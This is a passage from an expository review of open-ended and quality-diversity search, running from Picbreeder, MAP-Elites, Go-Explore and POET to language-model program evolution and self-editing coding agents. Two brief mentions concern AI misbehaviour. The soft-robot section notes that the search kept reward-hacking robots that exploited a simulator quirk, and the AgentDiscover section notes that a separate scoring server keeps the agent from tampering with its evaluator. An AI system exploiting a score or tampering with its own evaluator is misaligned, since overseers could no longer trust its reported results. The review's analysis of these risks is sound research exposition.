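In the bred Skull network, left-right symmetry is present from the early layers onward, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the copy made by gradient descent, the layers hold a patchwork of irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". The network is fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another.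 They compare it to software that repeats copied and pasted code instead of defining each function once, as good software would.

They also changed one weight at a time and watched the picture. Some single weights in the bred network open the mouth or make one eye wink, while every weight they tried in the copy distorts the image in a meaningless way. The butterfly and the apple gave similar results, and so did copies built from a more conventional type of node.

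Their explanation is the order of discovery. In the Skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth came before anything like a skull. Later pictures inherited these regularities. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process required learning them.

Kumar and colleagues do not claim that Picbreeder's search is better than ordinary training, and they mention another possible cause, which is that NEAT starts with small networks and grows them. However, they point out that NEAT also produced the bloated copies of 2011. This counts against the algorithm as the main cause, but it cannot separate the effect of the goal from the effect of removing the human selectors.

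How much the disorder matters depends on what happens to the network next. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained bred networks and their trained copies on part of the input only, first towards a variation of the pattern and then back to the original. After many such cycles, the bred networks had forgotten substantially less of the part left out of the retraining. This held only when the new pattern suited the way the network was organised, and too large a change broke that organisation. Still, the result is evidence that two networks with the same score can differ in how well they support further work.

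There is much weaker evidence that large AI models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake. They argue that disorder may survive underneath correct answers, which is possible, but correct answers are not evidence for it.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) have since obtained more orderly networks while keeping the target fixed. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, they call the Picbreeder evidence limited because the pictures are synthetic products of human curation. They trained networks on fixed pictures, repeatedly removed nodes that duplicated others in the same layer, and retrained what remained. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its inner patterns became clearer and more symmetrical.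 The effect depended on having the right number of layers for each picture, and the networks never became as orderly as the bred originals.

*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term to the score. While the main network learns to draw the butterfly, a second network learns to compress the main network's inner patterns, and the new term rewards the main network for patterns that compress well. The resulting copies are visibly more orderly. With the same term added, a small language-model-style network learning division modulo 97 typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps before it could solve problems it had not seen.

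Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this paper and the 2025 one, which gives the newer conclusion some weight. The 2025 paper had hinted that good internal order might require an open-ended search, but Sheppard and colleagues now think a well-chosen addition to ordinary training may be enough. If they are right, much of the harm came from scoring only the finished picture, and a fixed goal with a broader score could avoid it.

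### From pictures to science

Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to discovery in general in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Kumar and colleagues, who include both of them, restate its main point that inventors often made the stepping stones to a major advance without that advance in mind, and that the path makes sense only in hindsight. On this view, science, like Picbreeder, does well when people collect interesting results and build on one another's, and badly when they judge each step by how close it seems to a distant goal.

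Extending the argument from pictures to science has two weaknesses. First, scientists usually know something about the structure of their problem, so they can value an intermediate result for reasons other than its resemblance to the goal. A chemist looking for a drug, for example, does not rank molecules by how closely they resemble the finished drug. Second, the historical examples, like the Skull, are chosen in hindsight. Tracing a great discovery backward will always reveal unplanned steps, but it leaves out the unplanned work that led nowhere and the planned work that succeeded. A fair test has to compare researchers who have more freedom with similar researchers who have less.

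### Two ways of paying biologists

The nearest thing to such a test comes from American biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, working paper 2009, revised and published 2011) compared scientists under two kinds of funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, pays for projects. Its standard grant lasts three to five years, specifies what the scientist will deliver, and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation, pays for "people, not projects". Its investigators typically get five years of funding at a time and may change direction whenever they like. The first review is lenient, and those who lose their place get two more years of support while they look for other funding.

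The study opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who in 1980 asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. It worked, and when the grant came up for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. The story supports giving scientists freedom, but it is a poor example of search without an objective, because Capecchi had a definite goal.

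Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, who depended on grants from the NIH and elsewhere. They dropped people with no plausible counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

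By this estimate, an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%. The effect was larger for influential work. The number of papers among the most-cited 5% for their year rose by 55%, and the number in the top 1% rose by 97%. The two groups published at much the same rate for about three years, and the gap opened only after four or five, so a review at three years would have missed it.

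The HHMI scientists also had 35% more flops than the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues define a flop as a paper that ranks lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment, and they read the difference as a sign of riskier bets. But it may simply reflect higher output. If total output rose by 39%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share in the top 1% rose by about two fifths. This is only a rough check, because the figures come from different estimates. The subjects of the papers are better evidence of exploration. The HHMI scientists worked on newer topics, repeated about 10% fewer of their own earlier keywords, and drew citations from a wider range of journals.

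The main difficulty is selection. HHMI looked for scientists who had already produced an important paper independently of their former supervisors, and their output was rising just before they were appointed. Weighting can correct for recorded differences, such as earlier papers, funding, age and sex, but not for qualities that only the selection panel noticed. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have been good at spotting people who were about to break new ground anyway. They reply that scientists chosen merely as rising stars should not have produced more flops, but this argument is weaker if they had more flops simply because they wrote more papers. Azoulay and colleagues also note that adventurous scientists could not just apply, because universities nominate candidates for HHMI.

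Even if the appointments caused the difference, we can't tell which part of them was responsible, because HHMI scientists got longer funding, more money, detailed feedback and prestige along with their freedom. They did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists funded by the NIH.

HHMI still held its scientists to high standards. At renewal, each scientist submitted their five best papers from the past five years and defended them before a panel of eminent outsiders. About 16% lost their place at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second, where the decision depended much more on what they had achieved. In search terms, HHMI directed the exploration less but kept a demanding acceptance test. The program covered a few dozen people with exceptional records, and Azoulay and colleagues say it is unclear how easily, or at what cost, anyone could extend it to many more.

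## Keeping the best of every kind: robots, Atari games and self-made obstacle courses

Quality-diversity algorithms score every candidate but make each one compete only with others of its own kind. They recreated Picbreeder images better than a search for likeness alone. Lehman and Stanley, who proposed an early version in 2011, argued that selecting all kinds of creatures for speed at once would make butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers, which would be a poor way to find the fastest butterfly.

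Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the standard account of MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), the best-known algorithm of this family. The user picks a score and a few features along which candidates should vary. For robot designs, the score might be speed, and the features height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid of cells, and each cell has room for one candidate. The program places some random candidates in the grid and then repeats four steps:

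1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its occupant.
2. Change the copy at random.
3. Measure the copy's score and features, which determine its cell.
4. Put the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or the copy beats the occupant. Otherwise discard the copy.

The earlier four-bit trap shows what step 4 achieves. In that trap, 1111 scores 4, every other string scores 3 minus its number of ones, and a hill-climber that starts at 0000 stays there. Suppose MAP-Elites also starts at 0000, flips one random bit at a time, and has one cell for each possible number of ones.

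| Cell (number of ones) | Possible first occupant | Score | Average tries to fill the cell once the one above it is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 3 | (start) |
| 1 | 0100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0110 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0111 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 1111 | 4 | 16 |

The string 0111 has the lowest possible score, but it enters an empty cell, and no other string with three ones can beat it. It stays there until the program happens to pick it and flip its only zero. The whole search takes about 26 tries on average. Guessing strings at random takes only 16, so the archive is no help on a problem this small. In a single trap of 20 bits, the archive takes about 1,100 tries, compared with about a million for random guessing.

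### Neural networks and soft robots

In Mouret and Clune's first experiment, small neural networks had to decide whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a certain kind of pattern. MAP-Elites arranged the networks on a 512 × 512 grid by two features, modularity (how far a network splits into separate parts) and a measure of connection length. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm did. Its best single network was also significantly better, even though the ordinary algorithm searched only for the best network. Mouret and Clune suspect that the ordinary algorithm failed because the problem is deceptive.

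Mouret and Clune also found that most of the good networks had a parent in the same region of the grid, but the four lineages they traced back to the start passed through many different regions. They cite a further experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches that each targeted one cell. This is more direct evidence for stepping stones than the maze results, because it compares searches for the same cells with and without candidates from other cells.

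The second experiment was less favourable to MAP-Elites. The candidates were simulated soft robots, built from up to 1,000 small cubes of muscle, soft tissue or stiff "bone", and the score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Earlier evolutionary runs had rarely used bone, so Mouret and Clune made the share of bone one feature and the robot's size the other. MAP-Elites produced fast robots across far more of the grid than either of two ordinary algorithms, one of which also rewarded diversity. But its fastest robot was not significantly faster than theirs, and in the cells each method filled, its robots were further from the best known for those cells. It had spread the same number of evaluations over 16,384 cells, while the other two had concentrated on a few.

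The map also contained a thin strip of robots, a single cube wide, that were fast because of some quirk of the simulator. MAP-Elites does not protect against reward hacking, since it stores an exploit in its cell like any other high-scoring solution, although here the strip was easy to see on the map. Mouret and Clune called all these results preliminary, and some of the soft-robot runs had not finished. They also noted that the algorithm is not open-ended, because the user fixes the cells at the start and the search cannot add new ones.

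### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore applies the same idea to places in a video game. Its main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player may need hundreds of exact actions to get from one reward to the next, so a program that learns only from rewards gets almost no feedback. Pitfall, another test game, scatters its 32 rewards over 255 rooms and subtracts a few points for many actions, so programs learned to stand still or pace near the start.

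The usual remedy was a curiosity bonus, given when the program reached unfamiliar parts of the game. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suggest two reasons why this fell short. The first is detachment. Suppose a program starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one. Random variation then takes it into the eastern maze, where fresh bonuses lead it to explore to the end. By then it has forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the western maze, and it has already used up the bonuses that would lead it back there. The second, derailment, affects a program that does try to return. Such programs explore by adding random actions to what they have learned, and on a long, precise route one wrong action can end the attempt.

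Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of the places it has reached and returning to one of them before it explores. It shrinks each screen to a tiny grey picture (11 by 8 pixels in the first version) and treats screens that look the same at this size as one cell. For each cell, it saves the state of the game and the actions that led there. It then picks a cell, favouring those it has seldom visited, restores the saved state, and takes up to 100 mostly random actions. Any new cell goes into the archive, and a better route to an old cell replaces the previous one. These routes work only if the game behaves identically every time, so a second phase trains a neural network to reproduce the best ones despite random disturbances.

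Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, report these average scores:

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier program | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, hand-chosen cells, no restoring of saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

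The score on Montezuma's Revenge rose about fortyfold when people defined the cells by room, position, level and the keys the player held, and used some of the same knowledge to decide which cells to revisit. As with the end positions in the robot maze, much of the success came from people knowing which differences matter. In the last row, the program had to play its way back to each cell, using a network trained to do this. It still did far better than earlier programs, but those did not have the hand-chosen cells.

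A simulated robot arm provides a fairer test of the archive. The arm had to put an object on a chosen shelf and earned a reward only when it succeeded. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a curiosity-driven program the same hand-chosen cells as Go-Explore. The curiosity-driven program never earned the reward in 40 runs of two billion frames each. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves with 20 million frames of exploration per run, and 198 of its 200 runs went on to produce a reliable controller. The difference therefore came from how the two programs used the cells, including Go-Explore's ability to restore the simulator.

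Some kinds of research offer a close equivalent of that ability. An agent that edits code can restore an old version with almost no effort, but a chemist cannot restart a spoiled reaction from the middle.

### Obstacle courses that grow with their walkers

People set the task in all of these experiments. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a program that also invents the tasks. It keeps a set of obstacle courses, each paired with a two-legged simulated walker that has its own neural network. A few numbers define a course, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. From then on it does three things:

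- It trains each walker on its own course.
- At intervals, it changes the courses whose walkers do well. A new course must be neither hopeless nor trivial for the walker it starts with, which has to score between 50 and 300 there, and the most novel courses take priority. In the main experiment, 20 courses were active at a time, and the oldest dropped out to make room.
- It tries walkers on one another's courses, and a visitor that does better replaces the resident.

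In one run, the first walker learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees. POET then made a version of the course with small stumps, where a copy of the walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. When POET tried the standing walker on the flat course, it replaced the kneeling one and, after more training, scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. Standing had always been the better way to cross flat ground, but the walker didn't discover it by training only there.

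Wang and colleagues then took five hard courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers on them directly, five times each. A solution required 230 points, but the best score on each course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The score was deceptive in the sense used earlier. A walker loses 100 points if it falls, so these walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first dangerous obstacle.

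A stronger comparison used a curriculum, in which a walker practised on a series of courses that became steadily more like the target. This often worked for the easiest of three classes of hard course but failed on the other two. Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times with transfers switched off, and those runs solved no course in the hardest class. This is the best evidence in the paper, because only the transfers changed. Transfers were common, with a visiting walker replacing the resident in roughly half of the about 19,000 rounds per run.

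The comparisons with direct training and the curriculum have a weakness similar to the one in the Skull example. Wang and colleagues picked the target courses from those that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target set by someone else. The budgets were also less equal than they look, because each curriculum run got only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course's direct ancestors. That leaves out the steps POET spent on its other courses, although nobody could have known beforehand which courses would turn out to be ancestors. A full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

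This version was also not open-ended in the long run, because the obstacles had a maximum size. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity and optimisation.

### What mathematicians have proved

Experiments like these leave open whether the variety itself helped or some other detail of the software did, but a proof can settle this for a simplified problem. Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that had the same population size and made the same random changes. The only difference was that a new candidate had to beat the occupant of its own cell in MAP-Elites and the worst member of the whole population in the ordinary algorithm.

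One of their problems can be pictured as a network with 34 points on one side and 66 on the other, where every point is linked to all the points opposite. The task is to choose 34 points that touch as many links as possible. Choosing the whole smaller side touches all 2,244 links. Choosing 34 points from the larger side touches only 1,156, but this is a local optimum because exchanging one of them for a point on the smaller side lowers the count to 1,155. It takes three exchanges at once to get above 1,156.

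Qian and colleagues gave MAP-Elites one cell for each number of chosen points, so it keeps the best selection of each size even though small selections score badly. The best selection of every size up to 34 is on the smaller side, where each point touches 66 links instead of 34, so the program can reach the optimum by adding one point at a time.

The general theorem covers any problem with diminishing returns, where adding an item never hurts but adds less to a larger selection. If at most *k* of *n* items may be chosen, some item always closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap to the best possible score. After *k* such additions, the remaining gap is at most

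(1 − 1/*k*)^*k* < 1/e ≈ 37%

of the best score. MAP-Elites therefore reaches at least 63% of the optimum, in an expected number of evaluations that grows no faster than *n*²(log *n* + *k*). No algorithm can guarantee a better percentage in polynomial time. For the ordinary algorithm, Qian and colleagues proved that on networks like the one above, the expected time to get much beyond half the optimum grows exponentially with *n*.

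The second half of that result is weaker than it sounds, because a typical run could still be fast. The proof relies on a very unlikely start, in which one random candidate is exactly the local optimum and all the others break the size limit. Copies of that candidate then fill the population, and escaping takes so long that the average time is exponential even though such a start is so rare. The theorem also does not cover restarting a stuck run, which somebody would do in practice.

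In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied MAP-Elites with one cell for each number of ones, as in the four-bit trap above. They proved that it finds the best string in at most the order of *n*² log *n* evaluations for every score that depends only on the number of ones, however deceptive the score is. But when the score is the number of ones itself, which a hill-climber handles easily, filling all the cells still takes on the order of *n*² log *n* evaluations, while a program with a single cell finds the best string in about *n* log *n*.

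They also warn that the proof fails when the cells don't match the problem. Suppose the goal in the four-bit trap is 1100, and the score now falls with each bit that matches it. The stepping stone 1000, which has three correct bits, scores 0. It shares a cell with 0010, which has only one correct bit but scores 2, so 0010 takes the cell. The same happens among strings with three ones. Once both cells have filled up in this way, the program still keeps a variety of strings, but none of them is a single flip away from 1100.

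### The price of an archive

Someone therefore has to choose the cells, which takes knowledge of the problem. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) describes dividing up the space of behaviours as the main challenge of MAP-Elites, and *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) still says that expert users set the features. Go-Explore needed no such expertise when it used shrunken screens, but it scored only a fraction of what it did with expert knowledge.

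As in novelty search, each added feature enlarges the space to be covered. With ten intervals per feature, six features make a million cells. Many of these may be impossible to fill or lead to nothing useful, and the program has no way to identify them in advance. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites, which Mouret helped to create, needs a great many evaluations. These take little time in a fast simulator, but they may make the method impractical if each one requires training a model or running a laboratory experiment.

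*Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* (2023) points out that when scores vary by chance, a candidate that was lucky once can keep its cell against better ones. Testing each candidate several times reduces the problem but uses more of the evaluation budget.

Looking for variety only among candidates that are already good can save evaluations. Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018), in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*, tried this on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put any list of numbers in order. Correct networks are easy to make, but small ones are hard because removing a comparison usually breaks the network before other changes can repair it. A standard method that rewarded correctness and small size separately kept useless networks with a single comparison, because no others were smaller.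 Shahrzad and colleagues changed the scores so that size counted for little without correctness. They then took the top fifth of the population and bred from the half of that fifth that sorted in the most unusual ways. On most networks for more than 11 numbers, this produced better results than the same scores without the preference for novelty.

### Where archives are still in use

Researchers have continued to use grids of elites since the Atari and walking experiments. *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to time use, with some grids defined by the variables of a solution and others by its scores on several objectives. Systems in which language models rewrite programs also use archives.

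*DEI* (2026) uses a two-dimensional grid to evolve small programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer memory. One axis combines a program's length with how long it survives, and the other is the share of the memory it touches. The score that decides which program holds a cell changes from one iteration to the next, but *DEI* judges the quality of the results against a fixed set of human-written opponents that the search never trains against.

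## Programs evolved by language models against a fixed score

An archive helps a search that can take only small steps. A language model can rewrite a whole function at once, so a search that uses one may benefit less from an archive. Researchers have been testing this since 2025 on systems that evolve programs, nearly all of which optimize a fixed score.

### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

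FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, established the approach that later systems followed. It evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and found new constructions in extremal combinatorics, the study of how large a collection can get before it must contain some pattern. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits files of hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs thousands of model outputs, whereas FunSearch used millions.

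The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent program from the database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. Have a language model propose edits to the parent.
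4. Run the edited program through the evaluator.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database if it looks promising.

The evaluator defines the objective and stays the same throughout a run. Its scores guide what to try next and determine whether the final program is accepted. Diversity comes from the database, which combines a MAP-Elites grid with islands, separate populations that evolve side by side. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the grid's features. These are easy to compute but reveal little about how a program works. Two programs based on quite different ideas can have the same length and complexity, in which case they would compete for the same cell.

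Scoring programs on more than one measure can also add variety. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing for several measures often improved the result on the one they cared about. They suspect this is because programs that do well on different measures have different structures, so the model sees a wider range of good examples.

The best-known result from evolving programs with language models concerns the multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method repeatedly takes 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Rather than evolving the procedure directly, it started with a standard program that searches for such procedures and evolved that program through 15 mutations. The score was based on the fewest multiplications the program reached for each of several matrix sizes and the share of random starts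 that reached that number. A program could therefore score higher by matching the old record more reliably, before any program had broken it.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of a set of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported better bounds for Ramsey numbers, a classic problem in combinatorics. A fixed objective did not prevent discovery in these cases, but AlphaEvolve only works on problems where a program can grade the solutions.

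In ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, Novikov and colleagues found that evolution, context in the prompt, editing whole files and a strong language model all contributed significantly. But removing evolution eliminates both the reuse of good programs and the variety among them, so the contribution of the grid and the islands cannot be isolated from this result.

### An agent that edits its own code

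In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the archive more directly. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Their system tests each change on coding problems instead of requiring a proof. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, such as its tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, and a second model reads the log of a task the agent failed and proposes one improvement. The agent then makes that change to its own code. The new agent joins the archive whatever its score, as long as it can still edit code.

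An agent's chance of being the next parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10·(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + children)

The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 for a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the weaker agent becomes slightly more likely to be chosen. The formula does not measure how different two agents are. The search is open-ended, in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because it keeps weak agents and may return to any of them.

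The experiments ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub, and 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Version | Agent chosen for modification | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | any in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | always the best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
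| No archive | always the latest working one | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement | any in the archive, but the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The full system's 27-point lead on SWE-bench over the version without an archive overstates the archive's value. That version is worse than a hill-climber, because it builds on the latest agent even when that agent scores lower than its parent. The greedy version is a fairer comparison. Against it, branching off agents other than the best gains 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, where 8 points is four tasks out of 50. Zhang and colleagues give a single figure for each reduced version, so chance may account for some of the difference. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that its results are fairly stable. A single run on SWE-bench takes about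 two weeks, so repeating all the comparisons would take a long time.

The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two agents, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A strict hill-climber would have discarded both. They may have been true stepping stones, or good agents that scored low by chance. Only agents that scored above 40% and ranked in the top two went on to 200 tasks, and the rest were tested on at most 60. On 60 tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of about six percentage points. An archive is useful in either case, because it also keeps good agents that scored low by chance.

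### Judging an agent by its descendants

If benchmark scores mislead this kind of search, high-scoring agents should have disappointing descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured whether they do. They use the biologist Julian Huxley's word "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants, and define the agent's long-term value as the best result its clade is expected to reach:

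value(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)], taken over every *a*′ in the clade of *a* when the search ends

Here *U*(*a*′) is the share of tasks that agent *a*′ solves. Nobody knows this value during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the tests run so far in the clade and taking the share passed. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 5 and 4. Agent B passes 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 8. A's clade has passed 15 of 30 tests and B's has passed 18 of 30, so the system is more likely to branch from B. A greedy search that compared only the two parents' own scores would pick A.

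To test this, they took finished search trees and recorded the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then correlated this score with the measure each system had used to choose parents. For their own estimate, they also excluded the branch containing the best descendant, because the estimate would otherwise have included the result it was meant to predict. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, is an earlier system that always branches from its best agent.

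| Guide to choosing parents | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA, from the agent's score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, from the agent's score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, from the clade's results | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Even the correlation of 0.44 means that scores accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how well descendants did. But all the correlations are positive, so agents with better scores tended to have better descendants. In the four-bit trap, by contrast, the score tended to improve as the string got further from the goal. The benchmark was therefore a weak guide on average but not a deceptive one, though it could still have been deceptive in individual cases.

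Noise probably explains part of the weak correlation, because a score from a few dozen tasks is imprecise, and imprecision lowers a measure's correlation with anything else. Pooling tests across a clade reduces the noise, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the clade estimate would probably do better even if there were no stepping stones to find. The table also gives more weight to agents whose estimates are based on more tests. Without that weighting, the clade estimate's lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41, while its lead on Polyglot grows.

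The better guide led to slightly better agents. Starting from the same agent, with a budget of 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), the Darwin version 32 (53.3%) and SICA 30 (50.0%), but SICA broke down before using half its budget. The saving in computing time was larger. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin version 1,231, though some of the saving came from running tests and modifications in parallel.

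This method keeps the same benchmark as its fixed objective, but an agent can get credit for its descendants' later work. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that uses this clade measure, with a frozen evaluator doing the scoring.

### Sampling without selection

The Darwin and Huxley experiments compare one elaborate search with another. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked whether such elaborate searches were necessary, using two simpler methods. The first samples many separate programs from a language model and keeps the best one. The second generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without error, generates another batch, and repeats this for a few generations.

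Both methods use the score only as an acceptance test to select the winner at the end, not to decide what to build on. The second method does apply a minimal criterion, since a program has to run before it goes back to the model.

They compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and with AIDE, a system designed for machine-learning competitions.

| Tasks | Compared with | Separate programs did as well or better | Successive batches did as well or better |
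|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Programming contests | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The mathematical runs had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same Gemini 2.5 family. All the methods tied on two of the nine problems. The competition results suggest that building on earlier attempts matters for some tasks, because separate samples did badly on them. They do not show that the high-scoring attempts are the ones worth building on.

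Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem. AlphaEvolve's published result was also much better on one of the nine problems, finding how many equal balls can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found 593, while both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap does not isolate the value of its database. But it does mean that a tie at $20 may not hold at every budget. Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at larger budgets, and cite work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple pipeline competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

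How a person had set up the problem made the most difference. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the new comparison reached the same figure. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimise. All three methods now reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one. Forrest and Mitchell had made a similar point about bit strings, where the difficulty depended on the representation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which Gideoni and colleagues cite, also reports that a good formulation, or telling AlphaEvolve about a relevant theorem, could decide whether it improved a bound or got stuck.

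On this view, current systems explore freely within a space that people have fixed, and the larger gains come from changing that space. This supports some openness in choosing which question to research, but not in choosing which program to mutate.

In another experiment relevant to the self-editing agents, they used several methods to design scaffolds for competition mathematics. A scaffold is the sequence of calls to a language model that an agent makes. The scaffolds chosen by the automated methods all lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on new questions, and all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. With so few test questions, the searches had mostly selected for luck. The score of Zhang and colleagues' best Polyglot agent also fell, from 38.0% on 50 tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent's score hardly changed.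 More than half of the gain remained, but comparisons between scores on the small subset need some caution.

### Letting the agent run the search

Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, question whether people should choose the search strategy in advance. They cite Gupta and colleagues, who compared 30 fixed strategies at equal budgets and found that none was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems. In their own system, a coding agent decides which earlier attempts to look at, writes its own tools, runs experiments and submits candidates. A separate server scores the candidates so that the agent cannot tamper with the evaluator.

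The archive remains as a database of ideas, candidates, their ancestry and lessons from failed experiments. The agent can query it for the best candidate under each idea, which is what MAP-Elites would keep, but no rule requires this.

AgentDiscover had the best result on seven of eleven mathematical and computer-systems tasks and tied for best on the other four, with every method using the same language model and at most 100 submissions. The limit on submissions favours it somewhat, because its agent can experiment before submitting. Another test compared methods at equal cost on reducing the number of steps a simulated processor needs. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 steps for $25, while the best of four other systems reached 1,098 with up to $118. Letting agents direct the search does not by itself explain this result, because CORAL, one of those four, also does so and finished behind EvoX,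 which revises its strategy by a prescribed procedure.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute much of AgentDiscover's advantage over CORAL to how it handles the agent's memory. They argue that an agent that has worked on a problem for a long time sticks to its earlier reasoning and stops making progress. AgentDiscover ends the session when the agent judges that it has stalled, and starts a new agent that can read the database but not the previous agent's reasoning. After a stall of more than five candidates, restarting this way raised both the chance of an improvement and its size. Advice from a second agent helped further. In 15 matched comparisons, the new agent beat the previous best within two candidates 73% of the time with this advice and 33% without it.

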